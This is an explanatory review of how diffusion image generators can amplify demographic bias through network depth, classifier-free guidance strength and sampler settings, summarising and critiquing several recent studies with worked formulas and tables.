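The strongest evidence that a diffusion model's design can amplify bias comes from *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, in which Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) varied the depth of the network. Roos and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on faces, but they studied the sampler. In many diffusion models, the network first passes a noisy image through a series of encoding blocks, each of which produces a smaller and more abstract summary of the image. Later blocks expand the last summary back to full size. A deeper network has more encoding blocks, so it works with a more abstract summary.

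The researchers first made four training sets of handwritten sixes and nines, in proportions of 90–10, 80–20, 70–30 and 60–40, and trained networks with two to six encoding blocks on each. The two-block networks nearly matched the proportions in the data, while deeper networks didn't produce the rarer digit often enough.

They then trained networks on CelebA, where 58.32% of the faces are labelled female, and generated 10,000 images for the comparison:

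| Encoding blocks | Women in the output | Difference from the data (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.67% | +1.4 |
| 2, with more parameters | 59.15% | +0.8 |
| 3 | 60.82% | +2.5 |
| 4 | 62.78% | +4.5 |
| 5 | 69.64% | +11.3 |
| 6 | 71.15% | +12.8 |

A deeper network usually has more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so the number of parameters might have caused the trend. Hakemi and colleagues checked this by training a large two-block network with almost as many parameters as the six-block one, and its output stayed within a point of the data.

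The deeper networks' images were also more varied by a standard measure of visual difference, which rose from 22.9 with two blocks to 29.1 with six. A generator can therefore produce more varied images overall while producing fewer images of the minority.

With 10,000 images, sampling error is about one point either way, so the 12.8 points are well beyond chance for that network. It is less certain that depth was the cause. The paper gives one figure for each depth and doesn't show how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the training from different random numbers. Deep networks may also need more training to fit the data equally well. If the deeper networks' faces were harder to classify, labelling errors could explain part of the trend.

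Zhang and colleagues found small shifts on the same collection, which is also a reason for caution. They varied their network's width, not its depth, so the two results don't directly conflict. But a diffusion model can evidently learn to generate realistic celebrity faces without producing a much higher share of women than its training data contain.

### The argument from merged valleys

Hakemi and colleagues explain the effect with a picture of image generation as movement downhill. Noisy images lie high on an imaginary landscape, and images that resemble the training data lie in its valleys. Removing noise moves an image downhill until it settles in a valley. The argument then has three steps:

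1. More abstract summaries make the landscape smoother.
2. As the landscape becomes smoother, neighbouring valleys merge into wider, shallower ones.
3. A merged valley produces images of whichever group had more of the original valleys, so the minority loses its share of that valley.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 30% of the valleys belong to a minority and are scattered at random. The valleys merge in threes, and each merged valley goes to the group that held at least two of the three. The minority's share falls to 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% after one round of merging, 12.0% after a second and 4.0% after a third, while an even split would remain even. The paper gives a similar illustration by repeatedly averaging small squares of a two-coloured grid.

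The researchers take the idea from the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a new item by a vote among the k most similar training examples. With k = 1, an item that closely resembles a minority example gets the minority label. When k is as large as the training set, every item gets the majority label. Their smoother version gives every training example xᵢ a weight that falls with its distance from the new item q:

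weight of xᵢ ∝ exp(−‖q − xᵢ‖² / τ)

A larger τ spreads the vote over more examples. In the analogy, greater depth has the same effect as a larger τ.

The argument is weakest here. An exact denoiser does average the training images with weights of this form, but the noise level sets τ, which shrinks toward zero as the picture becomes clear. Network depth doesn't enter the formula. Two networks of different depths that both learned the exact score would have the same landscape and produce the same shares. Depth can change the shares only through errors in what the network learns, and the argument doesn't derive those errors from the training loss.

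The argument also borrows the vote from a classifier, which has to give one answer, while a generator can draw different groups from different starting noise. A group's share of the images depends on how much of the starting noise leads into its valleys, so the number of valleys doesn't determine it. If men's faces mostly lie near other men's faces, most mergers will happen within a gender and change the shares very little. The CelebA measurements don't depend on the argument, but they have no explanation without it.

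### Why a pull toward common features need not change the shares

The weighted average inside a denoiser can itself seem to cause amplification. In *Don't Play Favorites* (2023), Um, Lee and Ye added nearly the maximum amount of noise to CelebA photographs and had a trained diffusion model produce its best single estimate of each original. For faces typical of the collection, the estimate recovered features such as pose and gender. For unusual faces, it replaced their distinctive features with common ones.

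A result known as Tweedie's formula explains why. The estimate that minimises squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, each weighted by its probability:

estimate = E[x₀ | xₜ]

Here x₀ is the clean image and xₜ is the noisy one. When the noise is heavy, almost any training image could be the original, so the estimate is close to the average of the whole training set, and common features dominate it.

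Suppose a collection has 80 pictures of men and 20 of women, with so much noise added that all 100 look alike. The best single estimate of each original picture is then the same mostly male blend. If a program stopped there and labelled the results, it would count 100 men. But a diffusion model uses the estimate for only one small step and then estimates again from the clearer image, so with exact estimates 20% of its final images still show women.

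The arithmetic is correct at every noise level because the estimates are right on average. If the model gives each noisy picture a probability of showing a woman, those probabilities average 20% over all noisy pictures, however uncertain each one is. Um and colleagues likewise write that the full sampling process respects the data distribution. When they call diffusion models "majority-oriented", they mean that common kinds of image come up more often than rare ones, as in the data. The pull could change the shares if the network's estimates were wrong or the program's steps were too large.

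### Theories of how models learn majorities first

Errors in a trained network could well fall more heavily on minorities. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse gradient descent, the standard method of training, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They split the loss into a majority part and a minority part:

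L = L₁ + L₀

When the minority is very small, L₀ contributes little to L, and almost any adjustment that lowers L also lowers L₁. Training can therefore first move toward a "stereotypical" solution, one that would be best if the minority did not exist. Adjustments near that solution are tiny, so the model takes a long time to learn the minority's features.

In one test, with a minority of about 3%, the stereotypical solution's parameters differed by only 0.6% from those of the solution for all the data, but moving from one to the other took 469 more passes through the training set. In another test, Bachoc and colleagues trained image classifiers on ten classes of object after removing 99% of the pictures in one class. An 11-million-parameter classifier needed 292% more training to reach 90% accuracy on the rare class than to reach 90% overall. If it reached 90% overall after 20 passes, it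 would need about 78 for the rare class. A 42-million-parameter classifier needed 145% more training.

These results are about predictors, for which each item has a correct answer. Diffusion models also learn by gradient descent on a loss summed over images, so they may be slow to learn minority features in the same way. But slow learning mainly affects how well a model draws a group, and the theory doesn't predict how often the model will draw it. The results also don't support the depth argument, because the larger classifiers, which included deeper versions of the same design, generally caught up faster.

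Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, also study predictors, and they use "amplification" in another sense. Their mathematics covers ridge regression, a way of fitting a linear formula to data while discouraging large coefficients. They compare one model trained on two groups together with separate models trained on each:

amplification = gap in test error with the shared model / gap in test error with separate models

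If the separate models have errors of 2 and 3 and the shared model has errors of 2 and 5, the gaps are 1 and 3, so amplification is 3 / 1 = 3. Subramonian and colleagues show that amplification can exceed 1 even when the groups are the same size. In their simulations, longer training tended to increase amplification when the model had more parameters than training examples, and to reduce it when the model had fewer. An image generator with a large gap in error would draw one group much less accurately than the other, but it could still draw both in the same proportions as its training data.

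## Guidance strength and the share of the majority group

Image generators that take a prompt nearly always use classifier-free guidance, which pushes each picture harder toward that prompt. Guidance can change how often each group appears even if the network has learned its training data perfectly.

### Two predictions and a push

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance in 2021. It needs a network that can predict the noise in a picture both with a caption and without one, so developers train the same network to do both. To draw a picture, the program makes two predictions at every step, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, and combines them:

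guided prediction = ε_empty + w·(ε_prompt − ε_empty)

The difference in brackets is the change the prompt makes. When the guidance scale w is 0, the program ignores the prompt. At w = 1, it uses ε_prompt unchanged. Above 1, it adds more of the same difference to ε_prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* lists defaults of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for FLUX.2, so most pictures are made with w well above 1.

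People use guidance because unguided images are often poor. In *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, Li, Wang and Qu (2025) generated images for different class labels from the same starting noise. Without guidance, the images shared much of their structure, and their features blended into the background. Guidance made the images clearer and the classes easier to tell apart. But guidance also reduces variety, a trade-off similar to that of truncation in GANs.

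### The distribution that guidance aims for

A noise prediction is a rescaled score, so the formula can be rewritten in terms of probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the score with the prompt and the score without it is the direction in which p(y|x) grows, where p(y|x) is the probability that a picture x has the caption y. Adding w times that direction to the unprompted score gives the score of a new distribution, the target:

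target(x) ∝ p(x)·p(y|x)^w

Here p(x) is the unconditional model, the same network run with an empty prompt. At w = 1 the target is the ordinary distribution of pictures for the prompt. A higher w favours pictures that fit the caption most clearly. If one picture is twice as likely as another to have the caption "engineer", its probability relative to the other is 2 times what it is under p(x) at w = 1, 4 times at w = 2 and 8 times at w = 3.

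To see what this does to group shares, suppose p(y|x) has one value, a, for every picture of a man and another value, b, for every picture of a woman. Adding up the target over all the men gives P(men)·aʷ, and over all the women P(women)·bʷ. The odds of men to women are therefore:

odds(w) = [P(men) / P(women)]·(a/b)ʷ

Call these odds u at w = 0, where they describe the unconditional model, and c at w = 1, where they describe the unguided prompt. Then c = u·a/b, so a/b = c/u and

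odds(w) = u·(c/u)ʷ

In the first row of the table, u = 1 and c = 3, so the odds of men to women are 9 to 1 at w = 2 and 27 to 1 at w = 3. In the second row, 60% of the people the unconditional model draws are women, and the prompt without guidance produces equal shares of men and women.

| Women in the unconditional model | Unguided prompt (w = 1) | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% men, 25% women | 90% men | 96.4% men |
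| 60% | 50% men, 50% women | 60% men, 40% women | 69% men, 31% women |

The occupation in the second row has no majority group, but women make up a smaller share of its pictures than of pictures in general. A picture of a man is therefore slightly better evidence for the caption than a picture of a woman, and guidance exaggerates that difference.

With three or more groups, the same rule can shrink a majority. Suppose the unconditional model draws 70% white, 20% Black and 10% Asian people, and without guidance, the prompt gives 60%, 15% and 25%. At w = 2, the target is 41% white, 9% Black and 50% Asian. The Asian share grows because it is much higher for this prompt than for pictures in general. *Stay Fair!* reports that raising the scale in Stable Diffusion 3 increased the share of the majority perceived race for "author" but reduced it for "singer" and "scientist".

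Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt's images from images in general, which is often, but not always, a feature of the majority group. Similarly, in the simplified model that Li and colleagues analysed, one part of the guidance moves each image roughly in the direction from the average of all images to the average of the prompt's images.

### Why real models drift less

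By this formula, an occupation with 75% men at w = 1 would have one woman in about 3,800 pictures at w = 7.5. Real generators are usually less extreme. In *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 images for each of eight occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at what amounts to w = 7. The table compares their counts with the shares the formula would give for w = 7 if the unconditional model produced men and women equally often and the unguided model matched the training images.

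| Occupation | Minority gender | Training images | Generated images | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | Women | 15.0% | 3.0% | under 0.001% |
| Doctor | Women | 40.8% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Pilot | Women | 30.4% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| Technician | Women | 31.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Fashion designer | Men | 24.0% | 7.8% | 0.03% |
| Librarian | Men | 25.6% | 19.4% | 0.06% |
| Teacher | Men | 37.0% | 22.2% | 2.4% |
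| Nurse | Men | 11.2% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

The formula's predictions are close for doctors and technicians but much too extreme for the other occupations. The comparison with the training images also exaggerates the typical effect, because Kim and colleagues chose occupations whose output was clearly more skewed than the data. They took the training shares from Seshadri and colleagues, who had found that differences between captions and prompts explain much of that gap.

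The main fault in the formula is the assumption that p(y|x) depends only on gender. Whether a picture fits the caption "pilot" depends mostly on a uniform and a cockpit. In the extreme case, every picture with a cockpit has the same probability of the caption "pilot" and every other picture has a probability of zero. Raising w then multiplies the weight of every picture of a pilot by the same amount, so the gender shares don't change, even if 90% of the pilots are men.

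*Stay Fair!* derives a general rule that covers both cases. Rewritten to start from the unguided prompt, it is

odds(w) = c·[average of p(y|x)^(w−1) over the men] / [average of p(y|x)^(w−1) over the women]

where both averages run over the pictures that the unguided prompt produces. If the men and women among the pilots fit the caption equally well, the fraction is 1 and nothing changes. Guidance changes the shares when gender still makes a picture a better or worse match after the uniform and the cockpit have been taken into account.

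He, Rojas and Tao (2026), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, prove a related result for diffusion models that fill in masked tokens instead of removing noise. Assuming the model has learned its data exactly, they show that for items made of a single token, guidance moves probability away from items that a class shares with other classes and toward items that only this class has. Guidance has no effect if the class shares no items.

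They also show that a guided program doesn't always reach the target. It does so exactly with one token, but with two it overshoots, taking probability even from items that belong only to the class but have one token in common with another. The mismatch between target and output therefore doesn't always make the drift smaller.

### Changing the scale and counting again

The most direct test of guidance is to change only the scale. Kim and colleagues did this for doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers, with five scales and 1,000 images at each. As they lowered the scale, the majority gender's share fell, and so did the match between image and prompt, as scored by CLIP. Differences between training captions and prompts can't explain the change, because the network and the prompt stayed the same.

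Labelling errors could explain a little of the increase in the majority group's share at higher guidance scales. CLIP may mislabel more images at low scales, where image quality is poorer, and such errors pull the measured share toward 50%.

The gender shown in each picture depends partly on the random noise it starts from, so the researchers also looked at which starting points lead to the minority gender. In what they call a mode test, they generated pictures with the prompt "A photo of a female CEO", added noise to them, and then removed the noise using the neutral prompt "A photo of a CEO". The resulting pictures showed women more often than pictures generated from fresh random noise. The researchers conclude that the starting points that lead to women cluster in "minority regions". The test depends on the noisy pictures staying close to the originals, since complete noise would be no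 different from a fresh start.

Another experiment used the gendered prompt for only the first part of the process and the neutral prompt for the rest. The longer the gendered prompt lasted, the more often the minority gender appeared. The prompt used in the early steps can therefore determine a person's gender before the details of the picture exist.

### Separating guidance from the rest of the model

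*Stay Fair!*, first released in May 2026 and revised since, separates the effect of guidance from other sources of bias. Eunji Kim worked on both this paper and the previous one. It splits the total bias at scale w into two parts:

total bias = (share at w − share at w_ref) + (share at w_ref − target share)

Guidance bias is the change in a group's share between the reference scale, w_ref, and the scale in use. Model bias is the difference between the group's share at w_ref and its target share. For an ordinary generator, w_ref is 1. If the target share of women among engineers is 25%, and the model draws 22% women at w = 1 and 10% at its default scale, the model bias is −3 percentage points and the guidance bias is −12. By definition, the two add up to the total bias for any target share. For text prompts, the researchers measured total bias as the distance from an even split, not from the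 training data.

The first test of guidance used coloured handwritten digits, for which the training shares were known exactly. The digits stood for occupations and the colours, red and green, for gender. The training share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about 2 percentage points. The difference grew as the scale rose, with about two-thirds of the increase occurring between the two lowest scales.

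A further test used classifier guidance, an older method in which a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, steers the diffusion model. The researchers trained a second classifier on digits with the two colours' shares reversed. With this classifier, the same diffusion model shifted the colour shares in the opposite direction. The direction of the shift therefore depended on the guidance, not on the majority colour in the diffusion model's own training data.

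They also used classifier guidance to generate smiling people and blond people with a model trained on the CelebA photographs. Over guidance scales w from 0 to 13, the share of women varied by 20.6 percentage points for smiling people and 39.2 for blond people. Not all of this variation is amplification, because the condition has no effect at w = 0. If women are 58% of all the faces and 90% of the blond ones, for example, a perfectly accurate model's share of women would rise by 32 points between w = 0 and w = 1 when generating blond people.

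The text-to-image tests avoid that problem. The researchers generated 300 images for each of 33 occupations at each of five guidance scales. On the 9-billion-parameter "klein" version of FLUX.2, the share of women in images of an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across scales from 1 to 5. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the lowest scale was 2.5. The results on digits suggest that the share changes most at low scales, so this test probably missed much of the change.

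### Why men gain more than women

Earlier comparisons with workforce data found that newer generators amplify male majorities more reliably than female ones. *Stay Fair!* attributes part of this difference to guidance. It compares results at the lowest and highest guidance scales, using four prompt wordings for each of the 25 occupations with US workforce figures.

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
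|---|---|---|
| Male-majority cases in which men gained | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Female-majority cases in which women gained | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average gain for men in those cases | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average gain for women in those cases | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

For FLUX.2, these percentages are 50 of 52 male-majority cases and 19 of 48 female-majority cases. Majorities are based on the US workforce, and some are very small. For example, women are 50.7% of photographers and men are 50.6% of scientists. As in the workforce comparisons, a case can count as a failure to amplify a female majority even though the pictures became more skewed toward men.

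The formula suggests a cause. When c = u, the odds stay the same at every scale, so guidance doesn't change an occupation's share of women if it equals the unconditional model's share. On a graph of the share at a low scale against the share at a high scale, the fitted curve crossed the line of no change at 61% women for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2. The researchers infer that both models lean toward women when the prompt is empty. If so, an occupation with 55% women is below the unconditional share, and guidance lowers it further, as in the second row of the worked example. The inference is approximate, since the curve for the coloured digits crossed at 45% even though the colours were evenly split in the training set.

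To test the explanation, the researchers changed only the prediction that guidance subtracts, by moving the encoding of the empty prompt in the direction from "female" to "male". Subtracting a more male prediction makes guidance push less toward male images. If the empty prompt's gender lean causes the asymmetry, this change should reduce it.

The crossing moved to 52% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% for FLUX.2. The difference in amplification strength between the two sides of the crossing fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 for Stable Diffusion 3, and from 8.2 to 4.7 for FLUX.2. These changes are good evidence that the empty prompt matters, because the rest of the generator stayed the same. But more than half of the difference remained on FLUX.2, so something else must also contribute.

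Shifting the empty prompt had almost no effect on automatic scores of image quality. On FLUX.2, the score for matching the prompt went from 28.18 to 28.17, and a score that predicts human preference went from 21.15 to 21.18. On Stable Diffusion 3, the preference score fell slightly, from 20.29 to 20.23.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, the crossing was below 50% women, possibly because LAION contains more men than women. According to the formula, guidance should then push an evenly split occupation toward women, so it is a poor explanation for the general shift toward men that Girrbach and colleagues found in early versions of Stable Diffusion.

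The crossing may also help explain why small changes in wording matter so much. The researchers found that different neutral wordings for the same occupation can fall on opposite sides of the crossing, and guidance then drives their shares apart. Seshadri and colleagues had seen such a difference for attorneys.

### What an unguided model would draw

*Stay Fair!* assumes that an unguided model follows its training data. The researchers checked this only for the coloured digits. They could not check it for Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.2 because the training data of both are secret. Their results show that guidance increases the skew compared with w = 1, but they show an increase compared with the training data only if the assumption holds.

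Li and colleagues used FID, a measure of the difference between sets of images, to compare pairs of classes. Unguided images of two classes were consistently more alike than the training images of those classes. They point out that a model that had fully learned its data would not have this fault. They measured whole images, not group shares, but a model that makes different occupations look too alike could also pull each occupation's gender split toward the average, so unguided images may not reproduce the splits in the training data.

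Some guidance might then restore a skew that the model had lost. Suppose 75% of the people in the training images for an occupation are men, the unconditional model draws men and women equally often, and the unguided model (w = 1) draws only 65% men. Under the formula, the share returns to 75% at about w = 1.8, and guidance amplifies the training data's skew only above that value. At FLUX.2's default of 4, the share would be 92%. So if guidance's true effect is close to the formula, default settings would still amplify the skew, but by less than the rise from w = 1 suggests.

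### Two theories with different assumptions

Two recent mathematical studies seem to disagree about whether guidance loses minorities. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, find that it does. They assume that the pictures for one prompt form several clusters, or modes, of different sizes, and that the unconditional distribution is a single bell-shaped cloud centred on zero. The process then has three stages:

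1. While the noise is heavy, the clusters blur together and the score points toward their weighted average. Guidance pulls each path toward w times that average.
2. As the noise clears, the clusters separate. Each has its own region of attraction, and a path inside one ends in that cluster. The weaker cluster keeps a region that is the same at every guidance scale, but the first stage has left fewer paths there.
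3. Within each cluster, guidance draws the paths closer together, which removes fine variation.

In a simple example of the first stage, 25% of the pictures show women and sit at −1 on a line, while the rest show men and sit at +1. The weighted average is 0.5. At w = 3, guidance pulls toward 1.5, beyond the men's centre, so more paths are on the men's side when the clusters separate. With equal groups, the average would be 0 and neither side would gain. In experiments with large diffusion models, strong guidance early in sampling reduced the overall variety of images, and strong guidance late in sampling reduced variety in fine details.

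Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, prove that guidance reproduces the correct distribution in high enough dimensions. High dimensions are realistic for images, since an image is a very long list of numbers. Their basic setting has two classes, each a single bell-shaped cloud, and the distance between them grows with the square root of the dimension d. The prompt selects one class.

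The proof follows a path from noise to image. At first the class is undecided, and guidance speeds the path toward the right one. The attraction of that class then becomes so strong that the effect of the extra push fades, and the path rejoins the course it would have taken without guidance. Once the class is decided, it can be identified from the noisy picture alone, so the predictions with and without the prompt agree and guidance adds almost nothing.

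The correction is incomplete in lower dimensions. In a simulation with 16 dimensions and w = 9, the chosen class was centred on 5.56 instead of 4, and its spread was 1.68 instead of 2. In a similar simulation with 200 dimensions, such errors nearly vanished.

The two results can both be true because they make different assumptions about what a class contains. Pavasovic and colleagues treat a class as a single cluster, and by "correct distribution" they mean one with the right centre and spread for that cluster. Their class contains no separate groups, so no group can lose its share. Jin and colleagues assume several clusters within a class, and they list an earlier version of the other paper among the studies that assume only one. The high-dimensional proof would apply to engineers only if male and female engineers formed a single cluster. If they form two, each path must also end up in one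 of them, and which one may be determined while guidance is still affecting the path.

Both theories assume exact scores, so they leave out the network's errors. Jin and colleagues also do not divide the unconditional model into groups, so their theory can explain why guidance favours a larger cluster, but not the effect of an empty prompt whose images lean toward women.

### Fixes that alter the guidance

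Lowering the guidance scale is the simplest fix, but it makes pictures fit the prompt less well. Guidance can also vary during the process, though the two theories conflict on whether it should be strong early on. In the 16-dimensional simulation by Pavasovic and colleagues, guiding early and stopping well before the path settled on a class gave a centre of 4.12 and a spread of 1.98, very close to the correct values. According to Jin and colleagues, however, strong early guidance leaves the weaker clusters with too few samples. Their advice is more relevant to gender and race, which vary within a prompt. The prompt-switching experiment by Kim and colleagues also suggests that early steps strongly influence gender.

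Pavasovic and colleagues propose another change: multiplying the push by a power of its own size, so that a weak difference between the two predictions has less effect. On one image model, this raised a standard measure of variety from 0.582 to 0.631, but images can become more varied without any change in the shares of particular groups.

Kim and colleagues steer pictures toward minority regions by changing the prompt's encoding. For each picture, their "weak guidance" method picks a gender at random and adds a direction for that gender to the unused end of the encoding. The generator uses only the altered encoding in the early steps, then alternates between it and the original. Across eight occupations, this reduced the average distance from an even split from 40.3 to 16.7 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 48.1 to 34.9 in Stable Diffusion 3. Pictures mostly still followed a gender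 stated in the prompt, though for "a male nurse" the share of men fell from 100% to 90%.

*Stay Fair!* shows that corrections like this one also depend on the scale. Weak guidance became less effective at low scales, while the steering method in *Fair Diffusion* became less effective at high ones. In a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for fairness at w = 7.5, the share of women for an occupation varied by an average of 19.3 points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5. Training one model on randomly chosen scales reduced this variation to 12.0 points but increased the share's average distance from an even split.

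The paper's own remedy is to shift the empty prompt by a different amount for each user prompt. This reduced the variation to 9.4 points in the fine-tuned model, and from 15.9 to 8.4 in the ordinary FLUX.2. Finding the right shift requires many trial images for each prompt. A quicker version estimates the shift from ten images, but it is less effective. On Stable Diffusion 3, it reduced the variation from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8.

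A generator with this remedy keeps roughly the shares it had without guidance. If FLUX.2 draws 90% men for a job at w = 1, a perfect correction would keep the share at 90% at every scale. At the worst scale for each occupation, the corrected FLUX.2 was still 36 points from an even split on average, compared with 44.3 without the correction.

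## Sampling steps and added noise

Like guidance, sampling settings can change group shares without retraining. The sampler, which turns a trained network's predictions into a picture, can take more or fewer steps and add fresh noise along the way. Developers usually tune these settings for speed and image quality. Roos and colleagues changed only the sampling in trained models and measured the effect on bias.

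### How a sampler draws a picture

In the simplest scheme, Euler's method, each step moves the picture part of the way toward the network's current estimate of the clean picture. A step from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ gives:

new picture = estimate + (σ′/σ)·(old picture − estimate)

A step that halves the noise level moves the picture halfway to the network's estimate of the clean picture. This estimate changes as the picture gets clearer, so a large step relies on an outdated estimate for too long. Smaller steps reduce this error, but each one requires another run of the network. Heun's method runs the network twice per step to correct the step's direction.

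A sampler that does only this is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. A stochastic sampler also adds fresh random noise during sampling. If the network's score is perfect, both kinds reproduce the training distribution, as Khilar (2026) explains in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* In practice, the network makes errors and the steps have a finite size, so the choice of sampler can affect the shares.

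### Coloured digits, faces and lawyers

Roos and colleagues' simplest dataset contained handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. In the main tests, 90% of a digit's training images had that colour and the rest had another digit's colour. A second set, BFFHQ, consists of photographs in which 95% of the people labelled young are women and 95% of those labelled old are men. The researchers trained diffusion models on each set and measured the share of generated images that followed that set's pattern, such as a red 0 or an old man.

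With a stochastic sampler, the share was below the training share when there were few steps and above it when there were many, for both digits and faces. Similarly, weak guidance produced less bias than the training data had, and strong guidance produced more. But strong guidance did not exaggerate every link. In the model trained on ten digits, the 9s lost their grey backgrounds entirely at a guidance scale of 13, probably because guidance pushes colours away from the average colour, which is also grey. The researchers therefore studied guidance with only two digits, one red and one green.

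They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and used a deterministic sampler, DDIM, with 6 to 250 steps. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the number of women fell from about 51 to 13 per 1,000 images. An automatic score for image quality rose at first, then levelled off while the share of men kept rising. These results show that sampler settings change the output, but without the share of men among lawyers in the training data, we can't tell whether any setting amplifies the bias in that data.

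Chance probably doesn't explain the change, although the figures at high step counts are imprecise. The researchers had 5,990 usable pictures at 6 steps but only 673 at 250, and 1.3% of 673 is about nine women. Labelling errors are a greater concern. If women made up 1.3% of the lawyers at every setting, but the labelling model mislabelled 4% of the men as women in rough six-step pictures, the measured share of women there would be about 5%. This explanation is less likely because gender labels stayed accurate when the researchers added noise to real faces, and the share of men kept rising after image quality had levelled off.

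The paper is inconsistent about the training share for the faces. It gives 95% in its description of the data and in the results for the stochastic sampler, where bias falls below the level in the data and then rises above it. For DDPM, an older sampler, it gives 99.5%. Changing the number of steps did not amplify the bias in the DDPM test, but a share of 99.5% can rise by only half a percentage point, so the test could hardly have shown any amplification. In a test with two digits, changing the number of steps reportedly moved the share in the generated images from 46% to 74%, but the paper also gives the training share for this test as 99.5%. If that figure is right, every setting reduced the bias.

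### When fresh noise matters

In the digit tests, the sampler started at noise level 80 and worked down to 0. Fresh noise changed the share of each colour when it was added between levels 40 and 5, but made almost no difference outside that range. In a sample of ten pictures, the researchers could guess most of the final background colours once the noise had fallen to about level 15, while the digits were still very noisy. They did not repeat this check on faces.

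Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, explain why such a window exists. Their simplest example has two training points, −1 and +1. While the noise is heavy, denoising pulls every path back toward 0, so small random pushes fade. Late in the process, each path is close to one of the points, and a small push cannot move it to the other. In between, 0 becomes unstable, and a small push can decide which point the path reaches. If a noisy point is θ times the clean point plus √(1 − θ²) times pure noise, this instability begins when θ reaches about 0.64.

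Different features of a picture become fixed at different points in the process. Khilar paused 320 half-finished pictures at 12 noise levels, restarted each one 12 times from each level, and checked whether the results agreed. The model had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The choice between an animal and a vehicle became fixed earlier, at about twice the noise level at which the kind of animal did. The window for background colour may therefore be a poor guide to the window for gender.

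### Why more steps might favour the majority

Roos and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that with few steps, early numerical errors push pictures away from the learned distribution. Later steps correct the errors, but by then some pictures are heading for rarer results. The second is that fresh noise can make a picture jump from a path leading to one group to a path leading to the other, and more steps give it more opportunities to jump. Because most paths lead to the common group, the researchers assume that jumps toward it are more likely than jumps away from it.

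That assumption isn't enough to make the majority grow. Suppose 900 of 1,000 paths lead to the majority and 100 to the minority. If fresh noise diverts 18% of the minority paths and 2% of the majority paths, 18 paths switch in each direction and the split stays at 900 to 100. The majority gains only if a minority path is more than nine times as likely to switch as a majority path. With a perfect score and small enough steps, the two flows balance because the stochastic sampler then runs the noising process backwards. Any drift must come from errors in the network or from steps that are too large, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why those errors would favour the majority.

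The digit and lawyer experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the digit models, changing the number of steps had almost no effect on the share unless the sampler added noise. But the lawyer pictures came from a deterministic sampler, so jumps caused by fresh noise cannot explain them. Early numerical errors could, but those errors should affect the digits as well.

### When fewer steps increase the skew

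Sampling in few steps can also over-represent the majority group. Raya and Ambrogioni generated 50,000 faces in five deterministic steps with a model trained on CelebA. According to a face classifier, the share of white people, already the largest group, was higher than in the training photographs or in faces made with 1,000 steps. The researchers attribute this to the sampler taking too few steps in the decisive window. When they started the process later, leaving more of the five steps for that window, the racial mix became more varied.

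The samplers differed in more than the number of steps, since only the 1,000-step one was stochastic. The five-step faces were also much less realistic, with an FID of 28.5 compared with about 3.3, so labelling errors may account for part of the shift.

Large steps can nevertheless favour the majority even when the network is perfect. Suppose 25% of the training data sit at −1 and 75% at +1. A deterministic sampler starts at noise level 80, and each result counts toward the nearer group. Applying the formula for Euler's method gives these shares:

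| Noise levels visited | Minority share of the results |
|---|---|
| 80, 0 | 0% |
| 80, 1, 0 | 15% |
| 80, 2, 0.5, 0 | 19% |
| Many small steps | 25% |

A single step goes straight to the average of the data, about 0.5, which is nearer to the majority. With more steps, the sampler can adjust as each path begins to lean toward one group. Numerical errors therefore don't always help the minority, contrary to what the first hypothesis would suggest.

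Khilar's results also conflict with a simple rule that more steps mean more bias. The CIFAR-10 model generated some classes too often and others too rarely. A stochastic sampler with 256 steps, which is coarse for that method, roughly doubled this imbalance compared with more careful sampling from the same network. This suggests that both the sampler and the network contributed to the imbalance. Because CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, the test doesn't show how coarse sampling affects an existing majority.

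### Which setting shows what the model learned?

The same network can reduce a bias at some settings and amplify it at others, so it is unclear which result reflects what the network learned. Roos and colleagues suggest using the distribution that an exact solution of the denoising equation would produce, which sampling with a very large number of steps approximates. By that standard, the 98.7% figure is closer than the 94.9% figure to what Stable Diffusion learned about lawyers, and the additional women generated with few steps are a side effect of coarse sampling.

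But the equation they refer to contains no fresh noise, and they used a stochastic sampler when they found amplification for digits and faces at many steps. By their own standard, then, that amplification may not show what the models learned. Adding more steps would not be enough to find out, because a network with an imperfect score can produce different shares with and without fresh noise, however small the steps.

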